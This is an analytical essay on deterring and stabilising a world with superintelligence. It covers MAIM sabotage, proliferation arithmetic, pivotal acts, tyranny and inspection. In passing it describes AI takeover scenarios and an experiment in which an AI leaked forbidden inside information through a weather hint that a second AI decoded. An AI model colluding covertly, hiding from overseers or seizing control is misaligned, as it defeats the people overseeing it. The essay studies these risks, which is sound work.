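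Deterrence also fails against someone who doesn't mind the losses. A dictator in a deep bunker may care little about what happens to the population, and one who expects to lose power anyway may have nothing left to protect. An AI with backup copies might similarly not mind losing any one copy. A rival could still threaten its data centers and factories, since the AI could care about losing them or about the time needed to rebuild them. An AI would be hardest to deter if it could achieve its goals equally well in a ruined world.

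### How MAIM is supposed to work

In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a deterrence regime in which the damage comes before the attack. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear standoff. They argue that if one state built superintelligence alone, its rivals would be in danger whether or not it kept control. If it did, it could dominate them. If it did not, the AI might threaten everyone. So rivals would threaten to sabotage the project before it got that far:

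1. **Watching.** States monitor one another's AI projects, at first mainly through espionage. Later they might agree to checks on where advanced chips are, and to inspections of data centers.
2. **Trigger.** They look for projects that could upset the balance of power. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs design their successors without human researchers.
3. **Sabotage.** A state that sees such a project begins with covert action, such as degrading a training run. If the project continues, the state moves up an escalation ladder to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.
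4. **Backing down.** At each step the target can stop and negotiate. The saboteur's willingness to go further is supposed to show how seriously it takes the danger.

MAIM should keep the peace if each state makes no bid for dominance because it expects any bid to fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are vulnerable enough to create that expectation. Frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this would take time and money its owner could otherwise spend on staying ahead.

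The proposal also discourages states from hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise be slow to accept. They hope MAIM can prevent a destabilizing race for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verified arrangement.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose, as this comparison shows:

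| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Destroy the attacker's cities after it strikes | Disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds |
| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack | Progress toward dominance, especially fully automated AI research |
| **Need to identify the other side** | The victim has to know who attacked | Sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it |
| **Source of stability** | Each side's weapons can survive an attack | Each side's AI projects remain open to attack |

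In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes on AI projects a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They think MAIM should be judged on its own terms, since even nuclear deterrence has worked without fully meeting theorists' conditions for it.

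That is a reasonable reply to critics who only point out how MAIM differs from MAD. But it also means that the success of nuclear deterrence is little evidence that MAIM would work.

### Whether anyone could see the line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because its red line is clear. Everyone can recognize a nuclear explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI research has no comparable line. AI tools speed up researchers gradually, so a state can approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A model built to write software may also turn out to be good at AI research, and developers can make a model considerably more capable after its main training is finished. Even developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do, and a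 foreign government has to judge from much less information.

In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive debris on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says there will probably be no comparable evidence of the first superintelligence, so both sides might take some time to agree that it had arrived.

Inspections could help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. States might instead have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, and other states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

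Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require precise lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the U.S. power grid. Early sabotage could also show a rival where the line is. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Nobody has announced exactly what would get one shot down, but the uncertainty probably makes Russia more cautious.

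These examples show that a threat can deter even when nobody knows what the response will be. They are less helpful for AI because the forbidden act in them, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border, is easy to see. With AI research, the saboteur may be unsure whether a forbidden act has happened at all, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. These are easier to monitor, and a rival would have more time to respond. But states would also have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

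### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which penalizes the action even if it succeeds. MAIM relies first on denial, which may not be enough if sabotage only delays a project. Developers track training closely, so they have a good chance of noticing interference, and they can restart from a saved version. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly.

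The size of the prize makes this worse. Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth 20 if it succeeds. If sabotage stops it 90% of the time, the expected profit is 1 (a tenth of 20, minus the cost). Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to make the project an expected loss, or more than 99% of the time if the prize were worth 100. Leaders who dislike gambling might be deterred by less reliable sabotage, as MIRI acknowledges, but those who fear that a rival will succeed first might accept worse odds.

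In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also ask why a state would give up its project to avoid sabotage, since sabotage can at worst end the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. It might choose less alarming methods, and if it refused all negotiation, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions. This answer defends sabotage as a way to gain time, and the value of that time depends on what the rivals do with it.

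A state could also put its data centers in hardened sites or spread training across many locations. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that computing power is still concentrated enough to attack, and that moving it would be slow and expensive. But he also lists ways a determined saboteur could escalate, from assassinating researchers and firing conventional missiles to detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse from such a blast might set AI development back by years. He considers each of these steps much less likely than cyberattacks. So a well-dispersed project might leave its rivals a choice between giving up and risking a nuclear war.

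Keeping projects exposed to sabotage also creates risks. Delaney lists policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM, including building data centers far from cities and not adopting the strictest level of cybersecurity. Remote sites would reduce casualties from an attack. Weaker security would let rivals monitor a project, but it would also make the model easier for them and for criminals to steal.

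### Speed and escalation

Sabotage has to happen after the danger becomes visible and before the project succeeds. The analyst David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years according to most projections, and states could agree on earlier red lines if they needed more time. Mazarr adds that a state might be able to block an attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack began.

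If each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough, a false report could start a war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself, and that states would consider attacking a rival's project even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, agreed steps and regular talks would make those attacks less likely and less severe.

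The incentive to attack exists with or without a doctrine of sabotage, as the bargaining model in the previous section shows. But a doctrine can still increase the danger if it makes sabotage seem normal or commits leaders to act on poor information. Beliefs matter as much as real capabilities. In the exercise that RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes, participants' views about the advantage of reaching AGI first influenced how seriously they considered responses that could undermine stability.

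Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would work as intended, with the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. He gives a chance of about 70% that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to the three figures, which are personal estimates. Lowering each by 10 percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by 10 points gives about 39%, so even on the higher estimate MAIM would probably not work as intended.

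In 2026 RAND researchers proposed alternatives that rely on surviving an attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep watching each other closely, and avoid falling far behind. The largest part of his plan is resilience, which involves hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure and preparing society to recover from attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also call for a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster over winning the race.

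These plans and MAIM give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will develop unevenly, through many small steps, so no single moment will give anyone absolute power. If he is right, a well-protected project can reassure its owner without alarming its rivals. If one state could suddenly pull far ahead, the same protection might convince rivals that they had to attack before it was complete.

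### What the Cold War can teach

The nuclear record supports the limited claim that two hostile powers can live for decades with weapons neither can defend against and avoid full-scale war, even through crises, changes of leadership and large economic shifts. The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to political and ethical limits, including the belief that the American public would not tolerate a preemptive strike.

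But the peace sometimes depended on luck or on one person's judgment. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, officers on a Soviet submarine under pressure from American ships considered firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1979 a training program made American warning computers display a false warning of a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system that launched missiles on the basis of that report alone would have started a war.

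The absence of nuclear war in the 77 years from the first Soviet test to 2026 is also weaker evidence about the underlying risk than it might seem. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about 46%. At 2% it would have been about 21%, and at nearly 4% about 5%. The record is therefore evidence against a very high annual risk, but we can't tell from it whether the arrangement was safe or fairly dangerous. And a war that killed nearly everyone would have left few people to study it, so people looking back are likely to find a history of survival even if survival was unlikely.

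The record of past deterrence is even weaker evidence when weapons change quickly. Suppose each new generation of weapons has a 5% chance of breaking deterrence before the other side adapts. The chance that deterrence holds throughout is about 86% over three generations, but only about 36% over 20. If AI compressed 20 generations into a decade, decades of peace with slower-changing weapons would be little reason to expect deterrence to hold through that decade.

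Deterrence depends on whether states can respond to new threats as fast as they appear. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rapid AI progress could open windows of vulnerability, and that rivals might not notice when a state gets better at processing the intelligence it gathers. But the attacker would also have to adapt, because its armed forces would have to fit the new technology into their plans and its leaders would have to risk the country on something they had never tried. These delays give the defender time only if they last longer than the defender's own.

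### Protection for weaker powers

Weapons that make destruction easy can protect weaker states. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic resources, but they cannot simply impose their will on it. The United States is about 15 times richer than Russia and has far stronger conventional forces, but Russia can threaten nuclear escalation over anything it considers vital. Winter-Levy calls such contests a "balance of nerves", in which the side that cares more about the outcome can have an advantage over the more powerful side.

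The possibility of retaliation is a serious objection to the idea that offense-dominant weapons must produce a single ruler. If a cheap weapon can do terrible damage and survive a first strike, a country that falls far behind in AI might still be impossible to conquer. A state that wants to rule its neighbors may gain very little from superior technology if it cannot disarm them.

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival and territory much better than its trade or its influence abroad, because few rivals would believe a threat of nuclear war over a tariff. The period before a weak state has a usable arsenal is also very dangerous, because a stronger state may try to stop it from getting one. Better sensors or missile defenses threaten small arsenals most.

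Retaliatory weapons protect whoever controls them, which is often not the population. North Korea's arsenal makes foreign intervention less likely but does nothing to protect North Koreans from their own government. People who lost their economic and political power to AI would have the same problem if they had no weapon of their own and their rulers didn't depend on them.

Cheap weapons may also reach people whom nobody can deter. Other countries can retaliate against a small state's capital and government, but a terrorist group may have no territory to lose. As a weapon that could protect a weak country gets cheaper, more of these groups can afford it too. Fearon considers the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups a greater danger from AGI than the end of nuclear deterrence.

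## How stability changes with the number of powers

A weapon that a weak country can afford for its defense also increases the number of actors who could start a war. Economists have studied how many armed rivals can coexist without a higher authority, and when one of them absorbs the rest. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) defines anarchy as a situation in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Hirshleifer's examples, in a book chapter of the same title, include states competing for the world's resources, Chicago gangs during Prohibition, and elephant seals fighting over females.

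Hirshleifer thinks anarchy can be orderly and even stable, but is fragile. It can give way to a hierarchy, or to what he calls "amorphy", in which nobody tries to hold on to resources, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

### When rivals coexist and when one absorbs the rest

Each rival in Hirshleifer's model divides its resources between producing and fighting. If $F_i$ is the fighting effort of rival $i$, its share of the contested resources is

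$$p_i = \frac{F_i^m}{F_1^m + F_2^m + \dots + F_N^m}.$$

The exponent $m$, the decisiveness parameter, sets how much a given advantage in effort is worth. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its only rival gets 59% if $m = 0.5$, 67% if $m = 1$, and 80% if $m = 2$.

Decisiveness is different from offense dominance, because the formula doesn't distinguish an attacker from a defender. The formula also leaves out the scaling effects that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) points out that doubling both sides' resources leaves the odds in this kind of contest unchanged.

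Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if every rival's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

A simplified calculation shows why decisiveness matters. Two rivals start with 60% and 40% of all resources, and both always devote the same fraction of what they have to fighting. Each round of the contest decides what they hold in the next. The leader's share then changes as follows:

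| | Low decisiveness ($m = 0.5$) | High decisiveness ($m = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 60% | 60% |
| **After one round** | 55% | 69% |
| **After two rounds** | 53% | 84% |
| **After three rounds** | 51% | 96% |

Leads shrink when $m$ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. A weaker side could resist for longer by devoting more of its resources to fighting, but would then have less to live on.

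The second condition limits how many rivals can survive. Take a single contest for a prize worth 1, in which $N$ equal rivals each choose the effort that pays them best. After paying for the fighting, each is left with

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 - m\,\frac{N-1}{N}\right).$$

If each rival needs 0.05 to survive, there would be room for 20 if nobody fought, but there is room for only 10 when $m = 0.5$ and 5 when $m = 0.9$. More decisive weapons can therefore reduce the number of powers even if none is far ahead.

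Nobody has measured $m$ for conflict between advanced AI systems. Tyre's question about how many extra drones a less intelligent AI would need is partly about decisiveness, with intelligence counted as one of the resources. Resources also matter less when the weaker side can retaliate, as North Korea can.

Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, models how the number of rivals affects the distribution of power. Each generation inherits power from the one before, loses some to depreciation, invests in building more, and then competes for resources in a contest with one winner. In the model, competition keeps power widely shared in small societies but concentrates it in a dictator or a small oligarchy in large ones.

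This is because a lead matters more when there are more players. In the kind of contest Papazyan uses, a little extra power raises a player's chance of winning, $p$, by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. If two players have chances of 60% and 40%, $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 for both, so they have equal reason to invest. If one of ten players has a 20% chance and the other nine are equal, it is 0.16 for the leader and only about 0.08 for each of the others. The leader invests more and pulls further ahead, and the rest become discouraged.

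Papazyan studies political power within societies, and the results may not carry over to states or AI systems. The players in the model live for only one period, and Papazyan notes that the results change if players are very patient. Governments might be that patient, and an AI system that expected to exist for centuries might be even more patient.

### The arithmetic of proliferation

Weapons that let anyone destroy everyone create a simpler problem. If each of $N$ actors independently has a probability $q$ per year of launching an unstoppable attack, the chance of getting through $T$ years without one is

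$$(1-q)^{NT}.$$

With $q = 0.1\%$, the chance of fifty years without an attack is about 90% for two actors, 64% for nine, and 0.7% for a hundred. The risk depends only on the number of actors multiplied by the number of years, so a hundred actors run the same risk in one year as two actors do in fifty. To be as safe as two actors over fifty years, each of the hundred would have to be about fifty times less likely to attack, with a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000.

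The 0.1% figure is illustrative, but it is compatible with the nuclear record. Today's nine nuclear states have together possessed these weapons for roughly 500 country-years, and none has used one in war since 1945. If the risk were 0.1% per country-year, the chance of such a record would be about 60%, and at 0.3% it would still be over 20%.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because what makes an attack tempting for one actor may make it tempting for all. Suppose there is an even chance that retaliation works well enough to reduce everyone's annual risk to zero, and that otherwise everyone's risk is 0.2%. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that a hundred actors get through fifty years is now about 50%, instead of 0.7%. For two actors it hardly changes, rising from 90% to 91%. Shared uncertainty therefore gives a world with many actors much better prospects than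 the simple formula suggests, though still only an even chance of avoiding disaster.

Other effects of adding powers reduce stability. Any two rivals can frighten each other into a first strike, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of powers. Two powers make one pair, nine make 36, and a hundred make 4,950. A war between two powers may also draw in the others.

Each power's chance of attacking might also fall as the number of powers rises, because an aggressor has more enemies to fear. If doubling the number of powers halved the chance that each one attacked, the total risk would stay about the same. Pessimists and optimists about multipolar peace disagree largely about whether the chance falls in roughly this way.

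### Why the most ruthless owner might win

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects it not to happen. He assumes that developers learn to make AI systems that do what their owners want. He expects them to build systems that follow orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and because obedience may be easier to achieve than good values.

Herd also expects progress to be fairly gradual, so the first self-improving system would be too weak to stop every other project safely. It would have to sabotage rivals by hacking and then watch the whole world for new projects. This might fail or lead to nuclear war, so its owners might not dare to try. More people would then get self-improving systems, and eventually somebody would tell one to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, make itself smarter, and take over.

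Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but all are better off if nobody betrays than if everyone does. There is only one round because whoever attacks first probably wins for good, leaving nobody able to punish the betrayal.

Most owners might not face a prisoner's dilemma. An owner who would rather share the world than rule what was left of it would prefer peace as long as the others kept it, as in the stag hunt. But Herd's argument holds if even one owner prefers to attack. If each owner has a 2% chance of preferring to attack, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five owners and 64% with fifty. Tyre worried that attackers would choose the domain where defense is weakest, while Herd worries that the owner with the fewest scruples will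 act first, because more scrupulous people hesitate to order mass destruction even when it would bring them victory.

A commenter objected that Herd's position is inconsistent. If the first attack wins easily, the leading project can use the same abilities early on to prevent anyone else from building a rival system. If preventing rivals is too hard, a later attacker will also be unable to stop new ones from appearing, and its victory won't last.

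Herd agreed that the same abilities would serve both purposes. But he replied that a preventive act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. Decent people may therefore delay it until it would be even bloodier, and someone worse may act in the meantime. After further discussion, he concluded that the first groups to control such systems will probably try to stop their spread, even at some risk.

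This answer makes the argument depend more on the leader's willingness to act than on its technical ability. That seems right, because a leader that stays ahead will normally be the first to be able to take over. A ruthless latecomer can therefore win only if the leader hesitates, loses its lead, or fails to notice a hidden project. Herd thinks a handful of powerful systems controlled by a few governments could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless the systems find ways to coordinate that nobody has thought of yet.

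### Vulnerable worlds

Bostrom described the problem more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis, which Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown is true, is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world has no effective way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives.

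Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, two of which are especially relevant to the number of powers. In the "easy nukes" type, a few malicious people can easily cause mass destruction. His imaginary bomb made from metal, glass and an electric current is an example. In the "safe first strike" type, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation. Either one might then have attacked out of fear that the other would strike first.

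Reducing the number of powers would lessen the first of these dangers more than the second. If only two governments had access to an easily made bomb, most of the people who might use it would be unable to. But a world that went from a hundred powers to two would still be exposed to a safe first strike, since that requires only two governments. Bostrom therefore thinks the first danger calls for extremely effective policing and the second for global governance strong enough to restrain states. A government that could restrain every state would be a singleton.

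### Coalitions against an aggressor

Balance-of-power theorists expect states to join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them, as European powers eventually did against Napoleon. If they are right, an attacker in a world of several powers has to worry about bystanders as well as its victim. This risk is missing from the simplest version of Herd's argument, in which the game ends with the first attack.

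Whether the bystanders help makes a large difference when resources are decisive. In *Contest Dynamics*, the winner of a fight takes over the loser's resources. The table applies this rule to five equal powers, one of which tries to defeat all the others. It compares that power's chances if the other four fight together with its chances if it fights them one at a time.

| Decisiveness | Against a united coalition | One at a time |
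|---|---|---|
| $m = 0.5$ | 33% | 12% |
| $m = 1$ | 20% | 20% |
| $m = 2$ | 6% | 34% |

When $m$ is 2, the attacker has an even chance of beating its first victim. If it wins, it has twice the resources of the next victim and an 80% chance of winning again. The same decisiveness works against the attacker if the others combine before it has conquered anyone, so weapons that make a world of isolated rivals unstable can also make a prompt alliance very effective.

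Alliances do not always form quickly enough to stop an aggressor. Between 230 and 221 BC, the Chinese state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another. Each potential ally wants the aggressor stopped but would prefer that others bear the burden. In *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, the economist Michelle Garfinkel (2002) finds that this temptation also has a benefit. Members of an alliance put less into fighting because each relies on the others, which makes the struggle over resources less severe. Under reasonable conditions, this is enough to keep alliances stable even though their members will later quarrel over what they produce together. But less effort is a drawback if the purpose of an alliance is to punish an aggressor.

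Adding powers therefore may or may not make punishment more likely. If each bystander independently has a 20% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does rises from 20% with one bystander to 83% with eight. Game theorists get the opposite result in the "volunteer's dilemma", where one volunteer is enough and everyone hopes it will be somebody else. If a bystander that acts loses half of what each bystander gains when the aggressor is stopped, the chance that anyone acts falls from 75% with two bystanders to about 55% with eight. Punishment would be more dependable if the powers agreed in advance who had to act, and if no single power had to bear most of the losses.

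Theorists disagree about how many great powers make the safest system. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a system with two is more stable than one with several, because each power knows whom it has to watch and neither can rely on others to counter its rival. In 1964 Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that a larger number is more stable, because each power has less attention to spare for any one quarrel and an opponent in one dispute may be a partner in the next.

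Coalitions also need time to form. An aggressor that could disable all its rivals within an hour would never face one. Having more rivals makes this harder if they are vulnerable in different ways, as with submarines that an attacker has to find one by one. But if they all run the same software, an attacker could use a single flaw to disable them all. Ten powers that depend on one AI supplier might be easier to disable than three with their own systems.

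### Many systems as a check on one another

Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* goes further and makes a large number of powers the goal. The authors argue that if each entity is only a small part of the world, it gains more from voluntary trade under common rules than from trying to take over. They consider this arrangement more important than giving every AI good values, since an AI that wants more resources does little harm if it can get them only by offering something in return. They warn that the arrangement fails if one entity grows almost as large as the rest of the world combined.

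Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that a bid for sole control gives rivals a reason to attack first. Trying to escape the dangers of a multipolar world this way could therefore start the war it was meant to prevent.

Foresight's main model is the U.S. Constitution, which divides power among institutions that can block one another and gives each official no more power than the job requires. Foresight considers avoiding tyranny worth the resulting delay and inefficiency. However, American courts and legislatures check one another inside a state with one army and one legal system. In Bostrom's terms, that is closer to a well-designed singleton than to a world of independent powers. Some of Foresight's other examples, such as the Holy Roman Empire, had much weaker central authority and are closer to a world of independent powers, but they also had internal wars.

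The proposal also relies on strong defense. It calls for secure computers, and machines that monitor one another, so that nobody can easily take things by force. If a single cheap weapon could still destroy everyone, its owner would be dangerous despite being only a small part of the world.

Many separate AI systems may also amount to fewer powers than they seem to. A million copies of one model with the same aims would be closer to one power than to a million. Systems that can pass hidden messages might also cooperate against the people counting on them to check one another. Foresight describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI unfavorable inside information about Microsoft and told it not to disclose this, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in the company, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI understood the hint and changed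 its advice.

### From proliferation to monopoly

People who find the proliferation arithmetic convincing often conclude that somebody has to stop the spread. The leading project could stop it through a pivotal act. The United States and China could stop it together, each keeping its own systems and denying them to everyone else. Or the major powers could merge their work in a single world project. If that project governed its members, it would be a singleton formed by consent, and it would raise questions about binding promises that the other two options do not.

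The argument that some such monopoly is necessary starts from the falling cost of training a dangerous AI. If that cost halved every year, a system that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. A few governments could keep track of everyone able to spend a billion dollars, but keeping track of everyone able to spend a million would require far more intrusive surveillance. Acting early might therefore require less coercion than acting late. If Tyre is right about adverse selection, it also makes defense a poor substitute for control.

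Supporters of this view add that most people could still live well. The monopolists could let the public use AI for medicine and ordinary work while blocking its use for weapons. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1% of its output would equal everything the world produces now, so monopolists who cared even mildly about others could give everyone a comfortable life with a small share of their wealth.

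The supporters argue that if the less generous rulers wanted to keep everything, a generous ruler with highly destructive weapons could threaten to retaliate, much as North Korea can resist far richer states. If each of ten rulers has an independent 10% chance of being generous enough, the chance that at least one of them is generous enough is about 65%, compared with 10% for a single ruler.

This answer relies on deterrence to keep the peace among the rulers, although the argument for monopoly began with the claim that offense-dominant weapons make peace among many holders impossible. The two claims are compatible if deterrence works for a few holders and fails for many. But then the argument supports a small group of powers rather than a monopoly, and deterrence would not protect people living under one ruler. Ordinary people would also depend on the kindness of whoever has the weapons.

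A duopoly has other weaknesses. If each power has an illustrative 0.1% chance of attacking in any year, the two have a 90% chance of avoiding an attack for fifty years, but only about a 37% chance of avoiding one for five hundred. Each would remain exposed to a first strike that was safe for the attacker, with no third power to help the victim. To keep the number of powers at two, they would also have to shut out their own allies. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which slowed it, but there are now nine nuclear states.

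### Objections to pivotal acts

Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues that even planning to shut down other projects by force is harmful. He has in mind an AI developer that would use its system to hack competitors' computers, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, run mass media campaigns against them, or threaten them until they stopped.

Such a developer would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. Critch expects other organizations to stop trusting it, and its own staff to distrust one another as the team grew. Once it had a powerful system, it would be under pressure to act before anyone could stop it, perhaps rashly. Competitors would learn of the plan as employees changed jobs. Fearing for their property and even their safety, they would race harder and take less care. If a state had such a plan and other states found out, they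 might also launch the kind of preventive attack that the bargaining model predicts.

Critch also rejects the reasoning behind such plans. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets other projects continue. But he doesn't think the first successful developer therefore has to stop those projects itself. Before reaching AGI, that developer would probably have other surprising abilities to show influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

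Critch objects to AI developers holding emergency powers, but not to the powers themselves. He thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying computer hardware quickly without nuclear weapons, perhaps with electromagnetic pulses, in case an AI escapes or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. Using an AGI to carry out such an attack would add further dangers, because the system might be deceiving its owners.

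Several readers thought Critch had missed the main disagreement. People who favor pivotal acts often agree that government action would be better, but they don't expect governments to act in time. One reader complained that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other, so a group with wide political support can succeed with less powerful technology than a group without it. On that view, Critch's advice is strongest when there is still time to win support and weakest in a sudden emergency that only one developer can stop.

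### The danger of tyranny

Whether a monopoly is desirable also depends on what its holder does with it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose AI systems did all this work would not need anyone's consent, and no foreign powers would be left to support a rebellion. If such a ruler was cruel, or merely mistaken about something important, the harm could last indefinitely. Herd lists permanent dystopia as a possible result of letting the wrong person win.

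Choosing between monopoly and many powers therefore partly means comparing two risks. On the earlier figures, nine powers have a 64% chance of getting through fifty years without an unstoppable attack. If an attempt to establish a monopoly has a 25% chance of causing an equally bad war, it improves the overall odds only when the resulting monopoly has less than about a 15% chance of becoming a comparable disaster. If the transition were safe, the limit would be 36%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the dangers of getting to a monopoly count against it even if life under one would be fairly safe.

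Dividing control within the monopoly might reduce the danger of tyranny. A committee could require several members to approve any use of force, while one body ran the AI systems and another inspected them. But if each member could use the weapons alone, the committee would have the same first-strike problem as the powers it replaced. If all of them had to agree, one member could prevent the monopoly from responding to a real emergency. The designers would have to decide in advance which of these failures would be worse.

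One forecaster guesses that there is a 17% chance of a unipolar world, a 25% chance of a multipolar one, and a 58% chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future. To get these figures, the forecaster assumes a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try for a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it will try for a multipolar one. The forecaster also gives the unipolar attempt a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe, largely because a secret race leaves little room for safety work, and the multipolar attempt a 75% chance.

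Most of the predicted danger thus comes from the guess that the leader will choose the riskier course. If the first two figures were swapped, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 58% to 42%. None of these numbers is based on data. Leaders might also try for a multipolar outcome mainly when conditions already favored one, in which case persuading others to try would help less than the calculation suggests. The multipolar category also includes a world in which the nuclear states build one superintelligence together in a single data center complex, so the 25% is not an estimate of the chance that independent AI powers will stay at peace.

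## Detecting and punishing violations

Several powers could try to keep the peace among themselves by agreeing not to build certain weapons or AI systems. Each will probably keep such a pact only if it expects cheating to cost more than it gains. Suppose a cheater gains $G$ if nobody notices and loses $L$ if somebody does, and that others catch it with probability $d$. Its average gain is $(1-d)G - dL$, so cheating pays unless

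$$d \geq \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

When the penalty $L$ is 1, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a cheater who would gain 1, but deterring one who would gain 10 takes a 91% chance. Raising $L$ to 10 reduces that 91% to 50%.

The formula assumes that a cheater loses its gain when it is caught. If it can keep the gain and suffers only the penalty, even guaranteed detection won't deter it when $G$ is larger than $L$.

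Offense-dominant weapons make violations harder to punish, because a cheater whose first strike succeeds may destroy whoever would have punished it. Its rivals therefore have to detect a secret weapon early enough to act before it is ready.

### Finding a program in time

Suppose inspectors visit once a month, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of uncovering a secret weapons program. They will catch a twelve-month program 93% of the time, but a three-month program only 49% of the time. If governments need two months to organize a response, a discovery in the last two months comes too late. The chance of a timely discovery is 89% for the longer program and only 20% for the shorter one.

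Weekly visits would raise the chance of catching a three-month program to about 95%. But with the same two-month delay, the chance of catching it in time would be only 59%. More frequent inspections are therefore of limited use unless governments can also respond faster.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around how long a country would need to make a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material is nearly ready to use, and within a year if it still needs a lot of processing. Inspectors of advanced AI would need similar estimates, but nobody knows how quickly a future AI system could design and build a new weapon.

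The visits may not be independent, either. Inspectors who are fooled at a site once will probably be fooled there again, and if they don't know a site exists, twelve visits elsewhere are no more likely to reveal it than one.

### The attacker's dilemma

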